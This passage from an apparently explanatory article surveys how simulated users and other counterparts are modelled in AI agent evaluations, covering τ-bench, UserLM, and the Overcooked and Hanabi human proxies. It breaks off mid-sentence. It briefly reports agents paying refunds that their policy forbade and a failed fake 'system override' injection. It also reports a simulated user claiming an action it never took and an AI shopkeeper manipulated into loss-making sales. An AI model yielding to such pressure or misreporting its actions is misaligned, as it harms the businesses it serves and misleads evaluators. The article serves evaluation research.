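# How the other party is modelled when AI agents are evaluated

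## Why an agent's score depends on its counterpart

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing actions such as looking up a record, sending a message or making a payment. Most current agents have a large language model at their core. Researchers evaluate an agent by running it on a set of tasks and scoring the results. Some tasks involve only the agent, such as writing a program that is then run against tests. But when an agent serves customers, negotiates prices or shares a job with other agents, the result depends partly on what the other party does. To evaluate such an agent before it goes into service, researchers need something to stand in for that party.

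The agent under test is the AI system the evaluator is measuring. Its counterpart is any person or other AI agent it deals with, and a counterpart model is whatever stands in for that counterpart during the evaluation. Very often this is a simulated user, which is another language model playing a person who uses the agent.

### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the shop's written policy and then pays or refuses. A conversation counts as a success if it ends the way the policy requires. Cooperative customers give the order number and the reason straight away and answer questions. Terse customers write little more than "want refund". Strategic customers want refunds the policy does not allow, and they keep changing their story to try to get them. Suppose the agent succeeds with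 90% of the cooperative customers, 50% of the terse ones and 10% of the strategic ones.

The agent has the same model, instructions and tools in all three cases, so its success rate is a property of the agent and its counterpart together. The agent's policy, π, is the rule (usually a probabilistic one) by which it picks each action from what it has seen so far, and σ is the counterpart's policy. J(π, σ) is the expected score when the two interact, averaged over the tasks and over the chance in both parties' behaviour. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea in terms of reinforcement learning, where an environment has a "transition function" that fixes how likely each next situation is after each action. In a conversation the user is that function, since the user's reply is the next thing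 the agent sees, so changing the user changes the environment.

σ can also describe a whole population. If the shop knows what share of its customers belongs to each type, J for the population is the weighted average of the J values for the types.

| Customers | Agent's success rate | Share at launch | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Terse | 50% | 15% | 30% |
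| Strategic | 10% | 5% | 20% |

At launch: 0.80 × 90% + 0.15 × 50% + 0.05 × 10% = 80%

A year later: 0.50 × 90% + 0.30 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 62%

An evaluator who tests the agent only with a cooperative simulated user will get 90%, and one who looks for the most damaging customer will get 10%. Both measurements are correct, but neither matches the shop's result in either year, because each evaluator measured J for a chosen σ that differs from the one the agent meets in deployment.

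The choice of σ can also change which agent looks best. Imagine a more cautious agent that succeeds with 80% of cooperative customers, 70% of terse ones and 60% of strategic ones. With the launch population it scores 77.5%, slightly less than the original agent. With the later population it scores 73%, while the original agent scores 62%. In a test with cooperative users alone, the original agent would have scored ten points higher, even though it would have become the worse choice for the shop within the year.

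These figures are invented, but measured differences can be as large. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept one agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, fixed and changed only the language model that played the user. They used 375 tasks from the family of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated user under a written policy. All seven user models received the same instructions about whom to play, but the agent's mean score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across them, and from 58.8% to 88.6% on the 114 retail tasks. Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per simulated user, which leaves a standard error of roughly three to five points on each retail score, so chance is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap. An evaluator who swaps one simulator for another can change the score by more than many new versions of the agent would.

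*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) varied the behaviour of simulated customers rather than the model behind them. It tested customer-support agents with customers who followed one of 14 behaviours. The agents resolved 66% of tickets with plain cooperative customers, but less than half that share with customers who got a detail wrong and corrected it in their next message. This was largely because the agents had already paid out or changed a record based on the first message and did not undo it. The closest parallel to the strategic refund customer is a set of tickets from a fictional airline on which callers politely asked for money they were not owed. About nine in ten agents paid, even when they had the rule that forbade it. A crude attack on the same airline's agents, a fake "system override" demanding a travel credit, never worked. Each ticket came with only one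 behaviour, so differences between behaviours may partly reflect some having landed on harder tickets. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), many tasks went unfinished when users wandered off the subject, while impatient users did less harm, and none to one of the tested models.

### What the evaluator treats as possible

The 10% result depends on the uncertainty set, which is the set of counterpart behaviours that the evaluator treats as possible. The worst-case value is the agent's lowest expected score over that set. If the set includes a population made up wholly of strategic customers, the refund agent's worst-case value is 10%. If the shop has good grounds to believe that at most 20% of its customers will ever be strategic and at most 30% terse, the worst population in the set is the later one in the table, and the worst-case value is 62%. If the set includes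 only cooperative customers, the worst-case value is 90%, which is the same as the agent's ordinary score with those customers.

A worst-case value is a guarantee that covers only a chosen set of counterparts, and most of the judgement lies in choosing that set. If the set is too wide, an agent that would have served most customers well gets a low score. A set that is too narrow is most dangerous in bargaining, where tactics vary a great deal. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that training a negotiating agent against counterparts with too little variety in their tactics can produce "catastrophic overconfidence" when the stakes are high.

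### Two forms of overconfidence

An evaluation is overconfident if its estimate is too high, such as 90% when the true figure at launch is 80%. It is also overconfident if its uncertainty interval is too narrow to contain the true figure. This second error is easier to miss because the statistics look careful.

Suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 conversations with the cooperative simulated user and the agent succeeds in 900. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), a little under one percentage point, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 88% to 92%. The true success rate with the shop's customers, 80%, lies far outside it. With 10,000 conversations and the same success rate, the interval shrinks to between 89.4% and 90.6%. With fewer than about 35, it would be wide enough to include 80%. The interval describes how far chance could have moved the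 result of this agent with this simulator, and it does not account for the difference between the simulator and the shop's customers.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, worked out the same problem for opinion surveys and school tests in which a language model answers in place of people. Their interval is the simulated average plus or minus z·s·√(C/k), where k is the number of simulated answers, s is their standard deviation, z is the usual multiplier (1.96 for 95%) and C is a factor above 1 that widens the interval to allow for the model's misfit. As k grows, the interval shrinks towards the simulated average whatever C is, so the widening helps only while k is small enough. In their illustration, the true average is 0.4 and the simulated one is 0.6. The interval is too wide to be useful with up to about six simulated answers,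 and it no longer contains the true average from about 18 onwards.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls a simulator worth r respondents if its predictions are, on average, as accurate as a random sample of r people. The value of r is the variance of a single person's answer divided by the simulator's mean squared error. On 961 survey questions, sixteen language models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each. The same division for the refund agent gives 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1², which is 16. A shop that watched 16 real conversations would typically miss the true rate by about as much as the evaluator did with 1,000 simulated ones, and simulating a million would leave the evaluator's error about the same.

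Testing an agent with a second simulator offers less protection than it seems to, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Bang and colleagues combined all sixteen of their models and matched the accuracy of only about 25 respondents. When the best model missed by more than five points, the runner-up missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Survey answers are much simpler than conversations, so the exact figures probably do not carry over to agents. The reasoning about shared error still applies, both to simulators and to the people or models who grade the conversations. Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that when a signal is distorted, agreement on it is agreement on the distortion.

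Developers do not always know how large the distortion is. *CARE* (2026), which presents a system for improving customer-service agents already in commercial use, describes its simulator as "a modeled world, not a digital twin" and states that the developers have not yet measured how closely it matches their real traffic.

### How the counterparts shift

Even a simulator that matched the launch population perfectly would give 80%, but a year later the shop would be getting 62%. Distribution shift is a difference between the counterparts in the evaluation and those in deployment. It can happen in three ways, which need different remedies.

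The simplest change is in the mix of customers. If a shop starts selling in another country, for example, the share of terse customers might double while each type behaves as before. An evaluator who has kept separate results for each type can recalculate the weighted average with the new shares, and needs new tests only if an untested type appears.

The same people may also behave differently over time. For example, customers who wrote patient, complete messages in spring may write short, angry ones in December, when parcels are late. The success rates in the table are then out of date, and new weights will help only if the new behaviour resembles a type that the evaluator has already tried.

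The hardest case is a counterpart who reacts to the agent itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a theory of predictive models that change the behaviour they predict, in which D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once a model with parameters θ is in use. In one version of the theory, each person makes a best response, choosing the behaviour with the largest gain after subtracting the cost of changing. Suppose that an undeserved refund is worth 40 dollars to a customer and that making up a story takes 5 dollars' worth of effort. Trying is worth 36 − 5 = 31 dollars on average against an agent that gives in nine times out of ten, but 4 − 5 = −1 dollar against one that gives in one time out of ten, so a customer who cares only about money will try only against the first. The share of strategic customers thus depends on how the agent treats them,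 and the shop needs to know J(π, σ(π)), where the counterpart changes whenever the agent does. Conversations recorded under the previous, stricter staff would give too low a share. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) adds that groups learn about a new model at different speeds, so the population can keep shifting while the model stays the same.

The firm Andon Labs built a test in which language models run a simulated vending business. The AI company Anthropic then set up a small real shop in its San Francisco office to see how the simulated results would carry over. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), mischievous employees goaded the AI shopkeeper into selling them goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

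People may also behave differently just because a machine is involved. In the experiments reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 95% of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, about 75% when they delegated the report to a machine by giving it rules, and about 50% when the machine learned from examples. The parallel with the refund agent is loose, because the machine in those experiments acted for the participants, whereas the refund agent acts for the shop they would be dealing with. The parallel becomes closer once customers send their own AI assistants to ask for refunds. Those assistants, or the companies that make them, would also have good reason to keep adapting to the shop's agent, and Hammond and colleagues count such adaptation among the main sources of distribution shift.

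### The approaches and what divides them

Evaluators specify σ in several ways. The most common is a prompted simulator, a general language model instructed to play the user but not trained on how users behave. Some evaluators instead fit a learned response model to recorded behaviour of people or agents. Others search for an adversarial counterpart that makes the agent do badly. Still others run the agent with many different partners, including some held out from its development, and examine the spread of scores. Evaluators can also combine methods by fitting a model to the records and then searching within some distance of it for the behaviour that makes the agent do worst.

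The methods differ in how much an evaluator can claim to know about σ. A prompted simulator is only as good as the language model's idea of a customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people and found the simulated ones too cooperative, which created an "easy mode" for the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri and colleagues, 2026) describes whether simulated scores predict scores with real users as a question of calibration. Fitted models are based on real behaviour, but it is past behaviour, which matters if counterparts change or adapt. When several counterparts respond to one another as well as to the agent, testing the agent with each of them separately may miss what they do together. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that even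 a close resemblance between simulated and human answers cannot rule out systematic bias, but that a sample of human answers can correct for it if certain explicit assumptions hold.

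## Language models instructed to play the user

A prompted simulator needs only a general language model and a page of instructions, so an evaluator can build one before the agent has served any customers. It is also cheap to run. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as both agent and user, and the average conversation cost about 9 cents for the agent and 6 cents for the user. One run through all 279 tasks cost about $40. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) puts the cost of generating a new set of customer-service tasks at $725.

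The better argument for the method is that it gives the evaluator control. Two agents that serve real customers meet different people with different problems, and often nobody can establish afterwards how each conversation should have ended. A prompted simulator can repeatedly bring both agents the same problem, for which the evaluator has worked out the right outcome in advance. Simulated customers may be easier to deal with than real ones, but if they are easier by the same amount for every agent, the better agent still scores higher, which is often all a developer needs to choose between two versions.

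### A τ-bench task from start to finish

The best-known benchmark of this kind is τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in June 2024 with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, the simulated user receives an instruction that the agent never sees. One airline instruction describes a customer who wants to change a recent booking to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the agent cannot make the change, the customer wants it to cancel the booking and make a new one. The instruction also tells the simulated user to be concise.

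The agent has the airline's written policy and tools, which are functions for reading and changing a database of customers, flights and reservations. The simulated user opens by asking for the change. The agent calls a tool to look up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, booked at 6 p.m. the previous day. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets but lets customers cancel them within 24 hours of booking. It is now 3 p.m., 21 hours after the booking, so the agent should refuse the change, cancel the ticket and book the new flight.

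*Lost in Simulation* describes how a program scores the task once the simulated user ends the conversation. The task counts as a success only if the final state of the database is identical to the one state that the designers marked as correct, and the agent's messages contain any information the task requires. The program checks the messages by matching text. The agent can take any route to the correct state, and nobody has to judge how well it communicated.

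The scores are reliable only if the answer key is correct. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and self-contradictory policies. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, and its *τ³-Bench* announcement credits outside audits, especially one by Amazon, for much of that work.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

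A company needs an agent that handles the same request properly every time, so evaluators run each task several times. The instruction stays the same while the wording of the conversation can vary. One way to summarise the results is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can run k attempts against tests and keep one that works. For customer service, pass^k is more useful, because it is the chance that all k trials succeed. If each trial of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then:

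pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.8 and k = 4, pass@4 is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, while pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%. An evaluator does not know p, and estimates both figures from n trials of each task, of which c succeeded:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. If c of the n trials succeeded, C(c, k) / C(n, k) is the share of those choices in which every trial succeeded. With six successes in eight trials, pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%.

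The 41% figure assumes that the agent has the same 80% chance on every task. If it always solved the same 80% of tasks and never solved the rest, pass^4 would also be 80%. Actual agents fall in between. When Sierra launched a set of banking tasks in March 2026, the best model had a pass^1 (the ordinary success rate) of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. Equal chances on every task would have produced a pass^4 of 0.4%, so the model was far more reliable on some tasks than on others.

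### The τ-bench family in late 2026

In the original benchmark the user can only talk. Barres and colleagues added a telecom domain in which the user also has tools for operating a simulated phone, such as changing its airplane mode setting. The agent cannot operate the phone and has to tell the user what to do. To measure how much harder this made the task, they also ran a version in which the agent controlled the phone itself and had a written summary of the problem. Success rates were lower when the agent had to guide a user, by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini, both OpenAI models.

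τ³-bench, which Sierra released in March 2026, added the banking tasks and a set of voice calls. A banking agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 internal documents. In the voice tasks the simulated callers interrupt, speak with accents and call from noisy places, and the best voice agents completed 26–38% of tasks under those conditions. Leading models routinely pass 80% on the older text domains. On banking, Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, although part of the rise since March may come from a corrected version of the tasks that Artificial Analysis adopted in August.

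*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark in the family, has AI models build a customer-service agent instead of acting as one. The models work from a business's records and, in some tasks, can question a simulated client. Simulated customers that the models had not encountered then test the agent. The best model, Claude Opus 5, built agents that passed 23.9% of these tests, while a reference built by experts passed 82.2%. Shi and colleagues also replaced every policy value in the airline and retail domains, since a model could have memorised the public versions.

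### Why assistants make odd users

Developers train chat models to be clear, complete and helpful, but customers often leave things out, write in fragments and do not know which details the agent will need. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who typed a single unpunctuated line asking for "three things that the government does". GPT-4o, playing the same student, began "Hi there!" and said in full sentences that it wanted to understand the roles of government.

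Helpfulness also makes it hard for simulated users to withhold information. The simulators that Jain and Sandhu tested were all explicitly told to wait until the agent asked for a piece of information, but their most common error was still volunteering it early. One opened a call with a name and phone number the agent hadn't asked for. Such leaks can make a task pointless. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) tests whether agents can infer a user's preferences, so it restricts what the simulator knows.

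### Errors that change the agent's score

For τ²-bench, two annotators read each conversation in a sample and marked the simulated user's mistakes. They found at least one mistake in 47% of airline, 40% of retail and 16% of telecom conversations. Most mistakes were harmless, but some were critical, meaning they prevented the agent from completing the task. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar exercise for banking.

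| Domain | Conversations read | Critical simulator errors | Highest pass^4 for a flawless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 57% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 60% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 78% |
| Banking | 194 | 2% | 92% |

The last column assumes that critical errors occur at random and always cause a failure. An error rate that looks tolerable in a single trial can therefore make the maximum possible pass^4 low. That maximum would be higher if the errors were concentrated in the same few tasks.

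Simulator errors can also help the agent. Jain and Sandhu found that early disclosure changed the agent's success rate by only four points on average, and in more than half of their comparisons the rate went up. But in successful conversations with users who disclosed too much, the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it got the same credit for less work. Users abandoned the goal much less often, for example by stopping early or accepting an outcome that the instruction ruled out, but this lowered the success rate by about 51 points. Overall, the user had broken its instructions in 24.4% of the agent's successes. In one of them, the user said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

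In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), which tests agents on health records, the most common reason for rerunning a conversation was that the simulated user had left out a condition (41.8% of errors). *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, found that simulated callers hung up too early in 63.9% of the 714 trials its checker flagged. Some gave the agent a crucial detail and ended the call in the same turn, so the agent had no chance to act on it. Other simulated users continue for too long. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026), one version of the simulator booked a taxi and then kept asking for the other car models on its list in 252 of 500 runs.

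Some benchmarks are less sensitive to the simulator. When *AppWorld-UL* (2026) swapped the language model playing the user, the standard deviation of the agent's score was only about two points. This may be because the user's part is easier to play, since it seems to consist largely of answering the agent's questions about a task that has gone wrong.

The agent can affect how well the simulator follows its instructions, which is the result hardest to reconcile with the argument from control. Teja and colleagues wrote 500 long travel-booking instructions, with options to try in a set order, and changed only the style of the assistant's replies. The simulator followed its whole instruction in 62.8% of runs when the assistant named the task and said whether it had succeeded. This rose to 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, because the simulator could read in the conversation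 what it had already tried. The assistant itself almost never made a mistake. An agent that restates details therefore gets a more accurate simulated user than an equally capable but terse agent, and probably a higher score. The instructions were about 929 words each, so the effect is probably smaller on short tasks.

### Trackers, audits and real interfaces

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) proposed one repair, which is to make the simulator keep track of its goal. In the version by Teja and colleagues, the model writes a short record before each message, listing the current task, the steps it has tried, their results and what to do next. This raised the share of fully correct runs from 81.0% to 93.6% for medium-sized models and from 84.6% to 97.4% for a large one, but the smallest model fell from 25.2% to 16.8%. The tracker also nearly removed the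 effect of the assistant's style. Only repeating the goal at every turn made one of the medium-sized models worse. A tracker makes a simulated user follow its instructions more closely, but these tests did not allow users to change their minds or return to options they had rejected, as real customers do.

Evaluators can also look for simulator errors afterwards. EVA-Bench uses a checker to catch corrupted conversations. *From Conversation to Query Execution* describes rerunning them, but if a confusing agent causes more of the errors, discarding those conversations will inflate its score. *Memphis* (2026), a simulated task in which an agent has to get nine lamps delivered, keeps the trial instead. Its audit lists every simulator or grading error for or against the agent, estimates the probability that each one changed the result, and gives the range of scores the agent could fairly have reached.

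Tools can keep a simulated user's statements accurate, since a phone's settings are whatever the simulated phone reports. Barres and colleagues credit the tools for telecom's low error rate. But Jain and Sandhu found that, averaged over their seven simulators, users followed all their instructions in only 55% of telecom conversations, against 78–82% in the other three domains. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Jain and Sandhu used different models and a language model as grader. Still, tools only help if the simulator calls them, and the user that claimed to have turned off airplane mode had a tool for doing so but did not call it.

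In *VISTA*, Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026) have the simulated user interact with the website that real customers use. At each step the simulator reads the page, and a language model decides whether to act on the page, for example by clicking or typing, or to call a tool, such as one that looks up an order. The result of any tool call feeds into the next action on the page. Lu and colleagues tested this simulator on a shopping agent and an education company's support agent, and compared it with simulators that had only the website or only the tools.

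VISTA also measures how much of the agent the conversations test. One metric computes −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ N for each of the agent's N tools, where p is the probability that a given tool comes next, and averages the results. It is 0 if each tool fully determines the next one, and 1 if every next tool is equally likely. Lu and colleagues report that the combined simulator produced more realistic conversations and exposed a wider range of failures. However, their automatic score for realism checks the user's messages against the profile, goal and background knowledge in the simulator's own prompt, so a simulated customer who writes like an assistant could pass.

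### Personas and profiles from real conversations

Evaluators often add a persona to the instruction to get more varied customers. The telecom tasks have two: a patient 41-year-old office administrator and a 64-year-old retired librarian who is anxious about technology. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. With no persona, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse, so leaving the persona out does not produce an easy or average customer. Each task had only one persona, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

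Models also vary in how they play the user. The original τ-bench instructions include directions about mood and manner, and Zhu and colleagues found that models exaggerate them, a tendency they call "Directive Amplification". When told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the directions and 514 without.

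With GPT-4.1 as the agent in every run, removing the directions raised the average retail success rate across six simulators from 61.4% to 68.4% but barely changed the airline average. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the directions add artificial difficulty. Exaggeration is probably not the main reason, because the retail gain was largest (16.7 points) with GPT-4o, the simulator that exaggerated least, and under two points with GPT-5-mini. Some directions may be part of what the test is meant to measure, such as those telling the simulated customer to keep pressing for a refund.

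RealUserSim replaces invented personas with profiles of real people. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 7,275 profiles, one per user, from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Each profile contains up to 15 commands with examples from that person's messages. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, and the examples show how strongly to do it. The people in WildChat tend to be young and well educated, and they were talking to a chatbot rather than a shop or an airline.

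Zhu and colleagues tested the profiles by having GPT-4o re-enact 600 of the conversations, with and without a profile, and then judge whether the simulated user matched the real one.

| Aspect of the user | Match without profile | Match with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Language and style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Way of sharing information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
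| Pacing | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Overall | 24.2% | 45.3% |

Technical knowledge does a lot to raise the overall figures, but it matched almost every time anyway. On the other four aspects, the average match rate rose from about 7% to 33%. Even 33% may be too high, because Zhu and colleagues removed examples taken from the conversation they were testing but kept the commands. For people with only one conversation, GPT-4o had written those commands from the test conversation. GPT-4o also struggled to write messy text when told to, which is one reason to train models on users' own messages, as UserLM's developers did.

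Adding the profiles to τ-bench lowered the agent's average success rate by 3.2 points in the airline domain and 3.5 in retail, compared with users who had neither profiles nor directions. For individual simulators, the change ranged from a 15.5-point fall to a 7.3-point rise. Zhu and colleagues present the profiles as a realistic stress test, and some of the new failures are consistent with that. In a task about compensation, for example, a user wrote "GIMME A REFUND PLS" and the agent took it for a request to cancel.

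The simulated user caused other failures. In one task, it was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. When given a hesitant person's profile, it agreed to cancel at the first attempt, and the benchmark counted this as the agent's failure.

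## Models fitted to recorded behaviour

A profile taken from real conversations shapes how a simulated user writes, but the user's actions still depend on the underlying language model. An evaluator fits a learned response model to recorded behaviour, so the records also determine how often the counterpart agrees, refuses or gives up.

The case for fitted models is that a company needs to know an agent's average success rate before putting it into service. For the refund agent, that rate depends on how many of the shop's customers are strategic. A language model can invent a believable strategic customer, but only records of what customers did can show how common such customers are at this shop. For most business decisions, an average weighted by those records is also more useful than a worst case, which may describe a very rare customer.

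*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) draws on 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. In 374 of the conversations, Chen gave a prompted simulator the real exchange up to a certain point, had it write the customer's next message and compared that with the real one. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated messages weighed up the offer more often, at 40.1% compared with 21.9% of the real ones.

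Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The average error fell to about a fifth, but the simulator now made the eventual buyers too reluctant, and Chen concludes that prompting cannot fix the problem. That conclusion is probably too strong, because nobody can tell halfway through a conversation who will eventually pay. Even a perfect simulator would look too eager compared with the people who didn't buy and too reluctant compared with those who did. The better lesson is that Chen needed the records to discover that the first prompt made the simulator too eager and to measure how much the second one helped.

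### Maximum likelihood and behaviour cloning

A log of past interactions gives the evaluator many pairs (h, a), where h is the history up to some point and a is what the counterpart did next. A model σ_θ(a | h) gives the probability of each action after each history, and θ stands for its parameters. Maximum likelihood means choosing the θ that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, which is the θ with the largest value of

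Σ log σ_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

Suppose the shop's old agent asked 100 customers for an order number and 70 of them gave it straight away. A model with a single parameter p, the probability that a customer gives the number straight away, has a log-likelihood of 70 log p + 30 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7. A neural network fits such probabilities for many situations at once and can estimate the probability for a new situation from similar ones in the log.

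Behaviour cloning uses this method to imitate people's actions. It is ordinary supervised learning, with the situation as the input and the action the person took as the correct label. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the sum above divided by the number of actions, with the sign reversed, so minimising the loss maximises the likelihood. A cloned customer does what recorded customers did in similar situations, rather than choosing actions to get a refund.

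To reproduce a population, the model has to sample its actions from the fitted probabilities. If it always took the most probable action, every simulated customer would hand over the order number, and the test would omit the 30% who don't.

### Human proxies in Overcooked and Hanabi

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether agents trained only with other AI agents could work with people. They built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions into pots and deliver the soup. For each of five kitchen layouts, they had about 16 recorded games played by pairs of people. They split these games at random into two groups and fitted a small cloned model to each group. One model was used as a partner for training an agent, and the other, the human proxy, took the person's place in the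 test.

The test uses a second model because an agent can learn to rely on the quirks of the model it practises with, and testing it with that same model would reward it for doing so. But this doesn't guard against faults that both models share, and these two were fitted by the same method to data from the same small pool of players. Some models got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a model take a random action after three timesteps in the same position. Most of the models, when paired with themselves, then scored about as well as an average person on three layouts but much lower on the other two.

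The agents that had practised only with other AI agents did very well with their usual partners and far worse with the human proxy. An agent that had practised with the cloned model did much better with the proxy. In a study with 60 real people, the same agent still did better overall, but by a smaller margin. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the margin shrank because people adapt. When an agent always took the same route with its soup, people learned to keep out of its way, while the proxy could not learn during a game. The proxy therefore probably exaggerated how badly the other agents would do with people.

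Sixteen games are very few compared with the 147,621 in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), all of which came from a website for playing Hanabi. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see one another's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints about what to play. The best score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores zero.

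Even with so much data, cloning alone produced fragile players. In the three-player game, teams made up of copies of one clone scored zero in 66–76% of games. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore used the clone as a starting point and improved it with reinforcement learning, in which the model plays many games with copies of itself and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. To stop it from drifting away from human habits, they minimised a combined loss:

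L = (1 − λ) · L_RL + λ · D_KL(clone ‖ proxy)

D_KL(clone ‖ proxy) = Σ clone(a) · log [clone(a) / proxy(a)]

L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the proxy's probabilities match the clone's and large when the proxy rarely takes actions that the clone takes often. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Dizdarević and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.3.

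| | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Clones: games scoring zero | 11–18% | 66–76% |
| Proxies: games scoring zero | 0.04–0.1% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Clones: human moves predicted correctly | 67% | 51% |
| Proxies: human moves predicted correctly | 63% | 44% |
| People: hints given when a hint was possible | 47% | 49% |
| Proxies: hints given when a hint was possible | 45–48% | 46–47% |

The lower rows of the table come from two of the three checks on whether the proxies still played like people. One tested how well the proxies predicted the next move in human games not used for fitting, and they did slightly worse than the clones. Another compared habits such as how often players give hints, and the proxies were very close to people.

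Dizdarević and colleagues also paired the proxies with the clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.2 points with copies of itself but 18.9 in a team with two proxies, so their hinting conventions were evidently compatible. A version that started from the same clone but was trained without the penalty (λ = 0) averaged 6.9 in the same position. The result shows that the penalty preserved the clone's conventions, but it is weaker evidence about people because every proxy began as a clone.

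A lost game of Hanabi scores zero, but the lowest scores in the human records are 1 and 2. Lost games therefore seem to be missing, and the proxies may be steadier partners than real players. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the proxies with live players, a test they describe as the ultimate validation.

### UserLM: a language model trained to be the user

Developers usually train a chat model to write the assistant's reply to a user's message. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained a model, UserLM, to write the user's messages. They began with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat and removed near-duplicates, such as one template that people had used in 81,196 conversations. This left 384,336, of which about 344,000 went into training and the rest into validation and testing. No user appeared in more than one of these groups.

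To let an evaluator steer the simulated user by giving it a task, GPT-4o wrote a general description of what the user wanted in each conversation. UserLM learned to produce the first message from this description, and each later message from the description and the conversation so far. The description is kept general because the model merely repeats a complete one.

A conversation in which the user writes K messages gives K + 1 training examples. In the last one, the correct output is a marker that ends the conversation, so the model also learns when people stop. Naous and colleagues measured how well models predict these endings with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model finds most of the real endings and rarely stops elsewhere. UserLM scored 63.5. GPT-4o, which they had told to stop once the user's aim was met, scored 1.4 because it almost never stopped.

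They also measured perplexity, which is exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)) for a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words). A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between four equally likely ones. The table gives the models' perplexity on users' messages when they had the general description. UserLM was not trained on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations.

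| Model | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| UserLM, 8 billion parameters | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| UserLM, 1 billion parameters | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained as an assistant | 16.1 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained as an assistant | 21.4 | 36.3 |
| USP-8b, an earlier trained simulator | 21.8 | 30.2 |

The larger assistant model predicted users worse than the smaller one. UserLM also worked better when trained from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, than from a model already trained as an assistant. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions after reading the whole conversation, so they may reveal some of what comes next. But even without the descriptions, UserLM had by far the lowest perplexity, at 5.6 and 14.9.

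Naous and colleagues then used the larger UserLM to play users who wanted help with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. GPT-4o was always the assistant. Its success rate was 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. They present the lower figure as the more realistic estimate.

The perplexity results do support the view that UserLM writes more like a user, but the fall in the score adds nothing to that evidence. A simulated user who typed random letters would lower the score further. Three features of the experiment could have made the tasks harder without making the users more realistic:

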